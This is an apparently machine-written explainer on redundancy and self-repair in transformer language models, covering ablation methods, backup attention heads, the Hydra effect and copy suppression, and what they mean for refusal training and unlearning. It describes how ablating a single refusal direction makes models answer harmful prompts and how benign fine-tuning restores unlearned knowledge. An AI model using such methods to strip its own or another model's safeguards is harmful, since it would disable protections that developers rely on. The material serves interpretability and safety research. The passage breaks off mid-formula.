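# Redundancy in neural networks: how it protects safety behavior and obstructs capability removal

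## What does redundancy mean in a neural network?

A neural network is redundant when it can lose a part and still perform a function because other parts can perform it too. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers through repeated small corrections, and nobody assigns a job to any one of them. A trained network often does the same job in more than one place, so researchers who disable part of it may find that the behavior they were studying hardly changes.

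Redundancy can help or hinder AI safety, depending on the behavior. It can help a language model keep refusing dangerous requests after damage or tampering. It can also make it harder for developers to permanently delete knowledge from the model, such as how to make a virus more dangerous.

*Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (Bi, Zhu and Calhoun, 2025) traces how several fields have used the word "redundancy". In information theory, it has meant wasted bits since Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. Statisticians have mostly treated it as a nuisance, a sign of correlated variables or of a model with too many parameters. Neuroscientists came to see overlapping nerve responses as a source of fault tolerance, the ability to keep working after damage. This last sense is the one that matters for safety, though papers on language models also use the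 word in several other ways.

### How a transformer produces the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in some large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, at the end of "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", a head can bring in information from the position of "Mary". The MLP works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, simple units that each respond to some pattern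 in the vector. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in every layer.

Neither kind of machinery replaces the vector. Each adds something to it, so that for every layer

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), which has become the standard account. After the last layer, the network rescales the sum and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds relative to any other token by about 2.7.

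The additive design makes redundancy likely to arise. Several components can each raise the same token's logit, and removing one leaves the other contributions in place. A component's output also stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Removing an early component changes the input to later components, which may change their output in response.

### Switching a part off

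Researchers test for redundancy by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with some other value and observing how the model's output changes. A component is anything they can disable separately. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives as examples a neuron, an attention head, an entire layer and a direction in activation space. A direction is a fixed pattern of proportions across the entries of an activation vector. To ablate a direction r from a vector h, researchers subtract the part of h that lies along r, which is (h·r / |r|²) r.

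Three replacement values are common. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a collection of texts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another text chosen at random.

The choice of replacement value matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model, not an inherently neutral one. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It deletes information that later components needed, and it can also mislead them by making the input look like a different input or like nothing the network met in training. To isolate the first kind of harm, they searched for the constant replacement value that hurts performance least. For the median component of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, on a name-completion task, this ablation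 did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods therefore came from misleading later components rather than from deleting information. A poorly chosen replacement can make a component look indispensable when the network would have worked well without its information.

### Direct and total effect

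A component's direct effect is what it adds to the output with every other component held fixed. Its total effect is how much ablating it changes the output when later components can change in response.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, illustrate the difference between direct and total effects with a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. If that logit is 4.0 in the intact model, ablating the head while holding everything else at its original value lowers it to 3.5, a direct effect of 0.5. If the later components can respond to the altered residual stream, the logit falls only to 3.8, a total effect of 0.2. The 0.3 difference is self-repair, in which later components offset part of the loss.

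A component's total effect can also be larger than its direct effect. A head in an early layer may add nothing directly to the answer's logit and still be vital, because later heads depend on its output. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports large total effects and almost no direct effects in the early layers of a 7-billion-parameter model.

They also give a toy example that shows why a total effect of zero is ambiguous. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is normally 3 and f is a later component that depends on x. In one network, f always equals −x, so the output is 0 whether or not x is ablated. In a second network, f is normally 0 but becomes 3 when x is ablated, so the output is 3 either way. Ablating x doesn't change the output of either network, but only the second has a backup for x. In the first, f cancels x's contribution even when nothing is ablated.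 Measurements are needed to show how often real models repair themselves, and how completely.

### Five arrangements under one name

Researchers use "redundancy" to describe at least five different arrangements in neural networks. The most useful way to distinguish them is by what someone would have to destroy to remove a function.

Sometimes several mechanisms do the same job at the same time. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Without them, the model's top choice to continue "Diagnostic services play an" changes from "essential" to "crucial". To see how the six share the work, the researchers switched off the other MLP neurons in those layers, except for four that matter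 on a large share of all prompts, and then removed every possible combination of the six. They measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when the next-token probabilities match the intact model's and grows as they differ more. With all six neurons in place, the divergence was 0.06. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07, even when it was the neuron that could do most of the job alone. Removing that neuron and one particular partner raised the divergence to 0.65, removing a third raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56.

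Destroying a function built like this requires disabling several of the duplicates together. Someone who removes them one at a time will conclude that none of them matters. Not every group of neurons is this redundant. In another group, which copies words from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

A dormant backup does little until something else fails. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small and the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. Three attention heads help bring "Mary" to the output, where its logit is 2.57 higher than the logit for "John". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

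Removing the function therefore requires finding and removing the backups as well as the primary heads. Finding the backups is difficult because a perfectly dormant one can look exactly like a component that does nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that the two can match in their activity, in how sensitive the output is to them, and in the effect of ablating each alone, until the primary heads are removed.

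In a distributed representation, many units encode the information together. Bi and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers kept only a random sample of the neurons in a network's middle layers and found that accuracy on later tasks hardly suffered. Removing such information neuron by neuron would mean removing a great many neurons. But a pattern that spans thousands of neurons can still lie along a single direction in activation space, and subtracting that direction removes the pattern from all of them at once. Refusal in ordinary chat models seems to work at least partly this way. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) ablated one direction in each of four models, and the share of harmful prompts that drew harmful answers rose sharply. How hard distributed information is to remove therefore depends on what can be removed, such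 as individual neurons or directions in activation space.

Two routes through a network may also reach the same answer by different steps. Biologists call this "degeneracy". *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on the control of movement, uses that term where different structures do the same job and reserves "redundancy" for interchangeable elements. The distinction matters because whatever disables one of two identical copies will probably disable the other, while two different routes are more likely to fail separately.

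Evidence for alternative routes in language models is suggestive so far. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that overwriting the values of a few neurons can switch the answers of three small models. Two groups with no neurons in common could each produce the switch in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. The researchers identified these pairs from the models' scores and did not check them against generated text. Switching an answer through either of two groups is also weaker evidence of redundancy than still reaching the answer after one group is removed. If alternative routes exist, removing the function requires cutting all of them or finding a section they share.

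Finally, engineers call parameters redundant when they can prune, or delete, them without loss. Parameters can be redundant in this sense without backing up any others. On prompts that end in "an", Shilov and colleagues could keep their six neurons and the four general-purpose ones, discard the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those six layers, and still get nearly the same predictions, with a median divergence of 0.053. The discarded neurons are unnecessary for this prediction, but the model needs many of them for others. Pruning them leaves the vowel rule intact, so removing the rule requires disabling the small group of neurons that carries it.

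An engineer who prunes whatever looks idle in the intact model may delete dormant backups. The model will then behave as before until a primary mechanism fails.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text and picks up most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change how the model behaves. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material.

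Refusal training targets a disposition, while unlearning targets a capability. A capability is something a model can do, and a disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across situations. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls dispositions "propensities" and gives the example of a system that has the skills to assign staff to tasks but does it poorly because it lets gender or age sway its choices.

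They also give the difference a mathematical form. In standard test theory more capability never lowers the chance of success. With a tendency, there can be too little or too much. Offer a system $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, or $500 with a probability of 1%. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a reckless system and an over-cautious one both choose badly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make the probability of success proportional to

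σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)),

where θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits that the task tolerates, a sets how sharp those limits are, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. If u goes to infinity, the right-hand factor becomes 1 and what remains is the ordinary curve for a capability.

Any backup for refusal has to block dangerous requests without blocking so many others that the model becomes useless.

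The distinction also determines what counts as removal. A model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen may still know how to do it. Ablating a refusal direction only subtracts from the model's activity, yet the model then gives harmful answers, which suggests that it already had the knowledge. Capability removal aims to make the model unable to answer even when it doesn't refuse.

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is a multiple-choice benchmark called WMDP. According to *ICCU* (2026), it has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, and the knowledge it covers comes largely from pretraining. A falling score is hard to interpret because, according to *SHRED* (2026), it can reflect either real removal of the knowledge or just a broader disruption of the model's ability in that field.

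### One refusal and one deletion

Coalson and Hong wanted to train a model to keep refusing even when damaged. They retrained Llama3-8B in ten rounds. In each round they found a direction that refusal depended on, blocked it along with all the directions from earlier rounds, and trained the model to refuse anyway. Afterwards, ablating all ten directions raised the share of harmful prompts that drew harmful answers from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model, in which they blocked only the newest direction each round, the same treatment raised it from 0% to 97%, even though both models had learned several directions that could trigger refusal. Ordinary models also represent refusal in several features, and their refusal still collapses when they lose one, so finding a behavior in several places doesn't prove that it is redundant.

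Redundancy can also make knowledge hard to delete. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) covers experiments with TOFU, an unlearning benchmark that uses biographies of invented authors. After enough unlearning, the models no longer produced the target keywords, but fine-tuning on harmless text brought the keywords back. The most important factor was this text's similarity to the deleted material in sentence structure. In one setting, a few updates on structurally similar text restored the keywords, while text on the same topic restored nothing even after many steps. The biographies are harmless by design, but if hazardous knowledge behaves the same way, a customer's routine fine-tuning could restore a weapons recipe that the developer believed was gone.

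A capability may return in this way even if the network held only one copy of it, because unlearning may have left that copy in place and blocked its path to the output. In that case, a developer who searched for backups would be looking for the wrong thing.

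## What happens when part of a language model is switched off?

Researchers came across self-repair in 2022 while trying to explain how a small model completes one kind of sentence. Over the next two years, other groups found it in larger models and on ordinary text, and also found that much of it doesn't come from backups.

### The name movers in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the kind of sentence introduced earlier, in which Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to supply "Mary". They built their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored GPT-2 small by its answer margin, the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. Across 100,000 sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

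GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Wang and colleagues traced the answer backwards from the output and found a circuit, a subset of components largely responsible for the model's performance on a task. This circuit has 26 heads. Some of them detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John". Three "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output. A head spreads a total weight of 1 over the positions it draws information from, and the name movers placed an average of 0.59 on the right name.

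Most types of head in the circuit came in several copies, so the researchers checked whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated the three they had found all at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name is the answer. The margin fell by only 5%.

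Other heads now had large direct effects on the answer. Wang and colleagues picked the eight strongest and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, only four of these closely resembled the name movers. Two copied both names about equally, and the other two mostly copied "John".

The figures given earlier, a loss of 0.28 from a margin of 2.57, come from Gong and colleagues, who repeated the measurement in 2026 with a single sentence template and zero ablation, on four samples of 96 prompts. Their loss amounts to 11%, and the different prompts and replacement value may explain why it is larger than the original 5%. They also compared the damage from ablating heads together with the sum of the damage from ablating each alone:

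| Heads ablated | Sum of separate losses | Loss when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The gap in the last row depends on which eleven heads are chosen, since the two figures were about equal for random sets of that size.

The backups' output grew by 3% when Gong and colleagues removed one name mover, 8% when they removed two, and 15% when they removed all three. To test whether this increase caused the recovery, they ablated the name movers and held the eight backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

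Removing all eleven heads didn't destroy the ability. A margin of about 1.27 remained, and the right name still came out ahead on 71% of prompts. The list of eight is probably incomplete, since Gong and colleagues found two more heads that behave like backups. MLP layers may also contribute. Wang and colleagues could ablate any single MLP layer except the first without doing much harm, but the model failed the task when they ablated all the later layers together.

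The backups also can't account for the whole recovery. In the intact model, the name movers directly contributed 2.52 to the margin and the backups 0.57. After the ablation, the backups contributed 1.68. That gain of 1.11 is less than half of what the name movers had contributed, but the margin fell by only 0.28, so something else made up more than a point.

### The Hydra effect in a 7-billion-parameter model

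Wang and colleagues left open whether the same thing happens beyond the one task they studied. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues looked for it in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is baseball.

The researchers ablated whole layers rather than single attention heads. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the final position with the same layer's output on a different prompt, and averaged the results over 15 replacements. They measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

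They expected a layer's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, since ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. In most layers, the total effect was smaller. To see why, they measured every layer's direct effect before and after the ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one, but acknowledged that the comparison is loose because the model only partly recovers.

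The MLP layers changed too. Several of them had been lowering the logit of the top-ranked token, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. If a layer there contributed 1.0 directly to the logit, ablating it would typically lower the logit by about 0.3. Recovery was incomplete on average at every layer after the 13th.

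In the same study, when the researchers ablated layer 23, compensation explained 92% of the variance in how the later layers changed. The response was therefore highly predictable from one prompt to the next, but this doesn't mean that the model recovered 92% of the loss. Nearly all of the response came from MLP layers that lowered the logit less, and almost none came from attention layers taking over. Attention played the larger part when the researchers ablated earlier layers.

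### Erasure and true self-repair

McGrath and colleagues use a toy equation, y = x + f, to distinguish erasure from true self-repair. Here x is the contribution of an earlier component and f that of a later one. In erasure, which the MLP layers seem to perform, f cancels x even in the intact model. In true self-repair, f contributes nothing until x is ablated, and then replaces it.

In real networks, a later component only partly cancels an earlier component's effect, or only partly replaces it after ablation, which makes the distinction between the two more important. Suppose an early component adds 1.0 to a logit. In one network, a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, so the pair contributes 0.3. Ablating the early component removes both terms, and the logit falls by 0.3. In a second network, the later component contributes nothing until the early one is ablated, then adds 0.7.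 The pair's contribution drops from 1.0 to 0.7, so the logit again falls by 0.3.

In both networks, the direct effect is 1.0 and the total effect is 0.3, so the usual measure counts the difference of 0.7 as repair. But the network with erasure has lost everything the pair contributed, while the network with a backup has kept 70% of it. A developer who wants refusal to survive damage can rely only on the backup. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to check what the later component was doing before the ablation.

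*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case of erasure in GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", early layers tend to predict "love" again because it has already appeared. A head in layer 10 detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely. This copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

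The same head acts on the sentence about Mary and John. The name movers strongly predict "Mary", a word already in the text, so this head and a similar one in layer 11 push "Mary" down, though not far enough to change the answer. When researchers ablate the name movers, these two heads push "Mary" down much less, which offsets part of the loss. McDougall and colleagues calculated that the two heads account for 39% of the self-repair on this task.

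Weaker suppression after the ablation explains much of the recovery that the backups don't account for. In measurements by Gong and colleagues, the 133 heads that are neither name movers nor backups, including the two suppressing heads, contributed −0.77 to the margin before the ablation and +0.39 afterwards. Their gain of 1.16 slightly exceeds the backups' gain of 1.11, so about half of the recovery in the best-known example of backup heads came from other heads.

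When the name movers predict "Mary", the suppressing heads attend more to that name and the backups attend less. To find out what the backups were responding to, McDougall and colleagues took the signal that reaches them and removed the direction that stands for "Mary" as an output token. Most of the backups hardly changed, so they must respond mainly to some other part of the signal, which the researchers didn't identify.

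Both mechanisms also occur outside GPT-2. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia-410M, an open model built for research. The experimenters removed, one by one, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. The backup response grew as they removed more heads, and copy suppression had almost vanished by the tenth removal. Blocking only the direct path from the retrieval heads to selected backups didn't produce the backup response that full ablation did, which suggests that part of the trigger reaches the backups through other components.

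### One head at a time, on ordinary text

Tests on indirect objects and simple facts are narrow, and ablating an entire layer is a drastic change. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads while models processed general text. Their main experiment ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from The Pile, its training data. They also tested other models, the largest of which was Meta's Llama-7B.

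They defined self-repair by a formula:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect.

The head in the earlier example has a direct effect of 0.5 and a total effect of 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If later components did not react, self-repair would be 0. A value of 0.5 would mean full recovery, and anything higher would mean that the model predicts the token better without the head.

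The result can also be negative. If the same ablation lowered the logit by 0.8, the formula would give −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this "downstream breakage", because later components do worse without the head's output.

Most heads matter on only a few tokens, so for each head the researchers averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. In every model family they tested, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed it, which was more surprising because the attention heads and MLP in each layer of that model run in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after the last layer's heads to compensate for them. The only remaining step that could compensate was the rescaling of the vector just before the model computes its logits.

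### How rescaling offsets a loss

This rescaling is called normalization, and these models commonly use a version called LayerNorm. It divides the final vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. The rest of the logit calculation is essentially a weighted sum, so a token's logit equals that sum divided by S.

Ablating a head in the last layer changes the sum, and it also changes the divisor from S to a new value S′. The new logit is therefore

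new logit = (S/S′) × (old logit + change in direct effect).

Subtracting the old logit gives the form in which Rushing and Nanda present it:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

When a head strongly supports the correct token, other components usually do too, so the head's output points in much the same direction as the rest of the vector. Removing that output shortens the vector, which makes S′ smaller than S. Dividing by S′ instead of S then leaves everything that remains larger by a factor of S/S′.

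Even a small change in the ratio can look like self-repair. If the old logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and the ratio is 1.02, the new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69. The logit has fallen by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the formula gives a self-repair of 0.19, although no other component changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda checked the ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where that head mattered most. The ratio was above 1 for 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation could even raise the correct token's logit. The observed amount of self-repair thus depends partly on which replacement value researchers choose.

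They estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They limited each token's share to between 0% and 100%, because a few extreme values would otherwise have dominated the average. They describe the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement. They also sometimes call it a share of self-repair, but it is a share of the head's direct effect.

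Rescaling can't replace a lost function because it only amplifies the remaining contributions to the answer's logit. If the ablated head had supplied the whole logit, the sum in the brackets would be zero, and multiplying it by 1.02 would still give zero.

Rescaling doesn't account for most of the backup name movers' added importance either. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers but kept the normalization at its original values, the eight backups still gained 81% as much importance as in the ordinary experiment.

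### Anti-erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda also studied the erasure that McGrath and colleagues had seen in whole MLP layers, and traced much of it to individual neurons. An attention head raises a token's logit, and a neuron in a later MLP layer responds by lowering it. When researchers ablate the head, the neuron lowers the logit less, so the logit falls by less than the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call this "anti-erasure".

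One experiment ablated an attention head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. For each token, the neuron that offset the most damage had usually been pushing the output away from the correct token before the ablation, and did so less strongly afterwards. The MLP layer as a whole nearly always pushed toward the correct token, so measuring only the whole layer would have hidden this.

A few neurons can account for a large share of the recovery. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. When the researchers ablated one late head, the neuron that contributed most to the recovery restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens they examined.

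But the neurons that made the repair varied from token to token, so no one could find a fixed set once and delete it. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in a final layer change by small amounts that largely cancel out. Anti-erasure by a few neurons is therefore only part of what happens in an MLP layer after an ablation.

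### Imperfect and noisy

Rushing and Nanda call self-repair imperfect because ablating a head still lowers the correct token's logit on average. Ablation can therefore still help researchers find important components. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they tend to stand out even when self-repair hides much of their effect, though borderline components are easier to misjudge.

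The process is also noisy. For the same head, later components may offset almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another. Some heads in Pythia-410M look well repaired on average, but the results vary widely from token to token. For other heads, the size of the direct effect is a poor predictor of how far the logit will fall. Rushing and Nanda also had the impression that some basic types of head aren't repaired at all, including "induction heads", which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

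The 70% recovery in the Chinchilla model is an average for whole layers in the middle of the model, on prompts about facts, so we can't assume it holds for a single head or a particular prompt. The average may also be the wrong measure for a safety behavior, since an attacker needs only the prompts on which recovery fails.

Ablation can also put a network into an internal state that no text would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of this. The part due to rescaling seems to be such a side effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of what looks like repair comes from opposing components that were already active in the intact model.

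### From next tokens to dispositions

All of these experiments scored a model on its prediction of the next token, whether that was a name, a fact or the next word of an ordinary text. The models had gone through pretraining only and had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, so there was no refusal behavior to damage.

A disposition such as refusal has to hold over whole replies and across many ways of asking, and a change in one logit isn't enough to show whether it would. A loss of 0.28 hardly matters when the right name leads by 2.57, but it would reverse the order if the first word of a refusal led the first word of a harmful answer by only 0.2. A model might also begin with a refusal and then give the dangerous information a few sentences later, which a next-token score wouldn't detect.

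The self-repair formula can also miss the repair of indirect effects. Rushing and Nanda call it a strong limitation that they studied only the repair of direct effects. Suppose an early component recognizes dangerous requests and passes this information to later layers. It adds nothing directly to the first word of the reply, so its direct effect is 0. If ablating it would lower the logit for a refusal by 1.0, but a backup limits the fall to 0.4, the formula gives −0.4 − 0 = −0.4. This counts as breakage, even though the backup prevented more than half of the damage.

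To find such a backup, researchers would have to switch off the early component, once with the suspected backup left on and once with it off too, and judge the model's complete answers to dangerous requests.

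## Why do models compensate for damage they never met in training?

The parts of a language model don't fail in ordinary use. A backup for a head that never fails can't improve any prediction, so it's not obvious why training would produce one. McGrath and colleagues remark that the Hydra effect appears to waste parameters.

Researchers have proposed several explanations, with different implications for whether developers could predict which components will compensate and whether training the model differently would change how much they compensate.

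### Dropout, deliberate and accidental

Dropout is a training method that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at every step, which discourages the network from depending on any one part. When Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, they suggested that dropout, which is part of GPT-2's design, had caused them.

Models can develop self-repair without dropout. Google DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout or stochastic depth, a similar method that skips whole layers at random, and the model still showed the Hydra effect. Dropout might strengthen self-repair in models that use it, but researchers would have to compare models that differ only in their use of dropout to find out.

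McGrath and colleagues suggest that training might cause a "natural dropout", in which an update occasionally makes a component worse. A network with a second component for the same job would lose less accuracy until later updates repaired the first, so training could favor backups even when nobody deliberately switches components off. They did not test this conjecture.

Models can also become tolerant of damage without training on examples of it. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without MLPs on intact arithmetic sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then asked for the next number in new sequences where some numbers were corrupted. Their ten-layer model still answered correctly about half the time when 40% of the positions were corrupt. However, they damaged the input, not the network. The result also doesn't rule out natural dropout as the cause,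 since components could have broken during training even though the sequences were intact.

### A job left undone

Rushing and Nanda discuss an explanation called the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that many components refine a running guess at the next token, with each layer reducing the remaining error. Several layers may therefore contain components that can do the same job.

Suppose an early component adds a signal to the residual stream indicating that a name needs to be copied. The first attention head able to copy the name does so and adds a second signal indicating that the name has been copied. If researchers ablate this head, the first signal remains but the second is missing, so a later head copies the name. The later head doesn't need a separate mechanism for handling damage, because it responds to the first signal without the second as it would on any other text.

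Some of the evidence fits this account well. On general text, the backup name movers in GPT-2 small sometimes copy names in normal operation. Rushing and Nanda also report that these heads start copying names in the sentence about Mary and John when given the input that normally goes to the earlier name movers. That input still contains the signal to copy a name, but lacks the changes that the layers in between would have made.

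They also found "self-repressing" heads in GPT-2 Medium. When they tripled such a head's output and added it to the same head's input, the head's direct effect fell, as one would expect if the output includes a signal that the job is done. For other heads, the direct effect grew.

The iterative inference hypothesis doesn't explain why models don't seem to compensate for damage to induction heads or to heads that carry information from the previous token. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may always need these basic jobs, and so may have heads dedicated to them. Other jobs, such as steering attention away from "John", take several steps in a fixed order, which makes them hard for a later layer to repeat. Iterative inference therefore plausibly explains self-repair for simple jobs that several layers can do, but not self-repair in general.

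### Layers that correct each other

If layers keep revising a running guess, some of this revision should be visible in an intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for it by measuring the cosine similarity between the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream and the vector that the next layer adds. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

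In five of seven model families, neighboring layers tended to oppose each other, with an average similarity of about −0.2, but layers further apart did not. The researchers then scaled one layer's output before the next layer received it. Doubling the output increased the opposition, and the response was close to linear. Removing the output often made the next layer's contribution point in the removed direction, partly replacing what was missing.

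When a layer in Llama-3.1-8B corrects the previous layer's output, it cancels some parts almost completely and strengthens others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer outputs several possible meanings and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, the possible meanings might be hundreds, thousands and millions. They did not test this interpretation directly.

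The two exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. The researchers tentatively link this to dropout, which both use. If they are right, dropout discourages this kind of correction, whereas the original hypothesis was that dropout causes compensation. But GPT-2 small still recovers when it loses its name movers, so correction between neighboring layers can't be the only source of self-repair.

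*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* describes a slower form of revision in the Pythia models. In the four smaller models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters), the margin in favor of the right name rises above its final value partway through the network and then falls. In the two larger models (6.9 and 12 billion), the margin is highest at the output. The paper proposes that the smaller models overshoot and then use copy suppression to correct themselves.

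If copy suppression eases when the early signal weakens, that would explain why the smaller models compensate better. In the intact Pythia-410M, copy suppression lowers the margin by about 1.1 logits, so there is plenty of suppression to lift. In Pythia-12B it lowers the margin by only 0.2. After ablation of heads with a combined direct effect of 0.5 logits, the smaller model recovered the entire loss, while the larger one still lost about 0.38. Copy suppression and the overshoot also developed broadly together during training, but the researchers did not intervene to test whether one causes the other.

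### Side effects of the experiment

Some self-repair may be a side effect of ablation, because training never shaped a network's response to states that no text would produce. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair served a purpose, but became more cautious after finding that normalization contributes to it.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests whether self-repair is only a general reaction to strange states, in which case any disturbance of the same size should provoke it. The paper compares ablations in an image model with equally large disturbances at the same position that were unrelated to what the ablated block had computed. Compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance. This is evidence that self-repair is not only a general reaction, though language models may behave differently.

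Models also compensate when heads are damaged but not switched off completely. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, so the affected heads keep working but less accurately. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports that quantizing ten heads in Pythia-410M reduced their direct contribution by 1.70 logits, while the answer margin fell by only 0.54. The researchers deliberately used poor settings, so the numbers don't describe a normal compressed model.

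### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) argues that the puzzle comes from treating ablation as an on-off switch, when it is one point on a scale of signal strength. A component that always responds in proportion to a signal will also respond when ablation removes the signal, without having to detect any damage.

The researchers tested this by having models judge factual statements true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each of four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, they found one or two "core" neurons that contributed much of the verdict. Replacing these neurons' values with those from the partner statement reduced the model's margin for the right verdict by 53 to 57%.

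They call the signal strength the dose, λ. At λ = 1 the core neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 it carries no information about whether the statement is true, and at λ = −1 it has the value that belongs to the partner. If an experimenter sets the neuron to a value v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the statement itself.

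Suppose a neuron normally has the value 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint is 4, and the formula gives these doses:

| Value set by the experimenter | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −2 | +2 |

Zero ablation doesn't remove the signal here. On the true statement, it pushes the neuron past the value that stands for "false", and on the false statement, it doubles the correct signal. Mean ablation would give a dose of 0 if the average were 4. Resample ablation gives a dose that depends on which other text supplies the value. With these methods, experimenters don't choose the dose, and it can differ between prompts, which may be one reason self-repair looks so noisy.

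The researchers next measured how later parts of the network responded. They chose neurons and other directions whose output raises or lowers words for truth or falsehood. For each one, they measured how much the margin for the right verdict depended on it at different doses. A positive contribution E supports the right verdict, and a negative one opposes it. They propose that

E(λ) = own + γλ.

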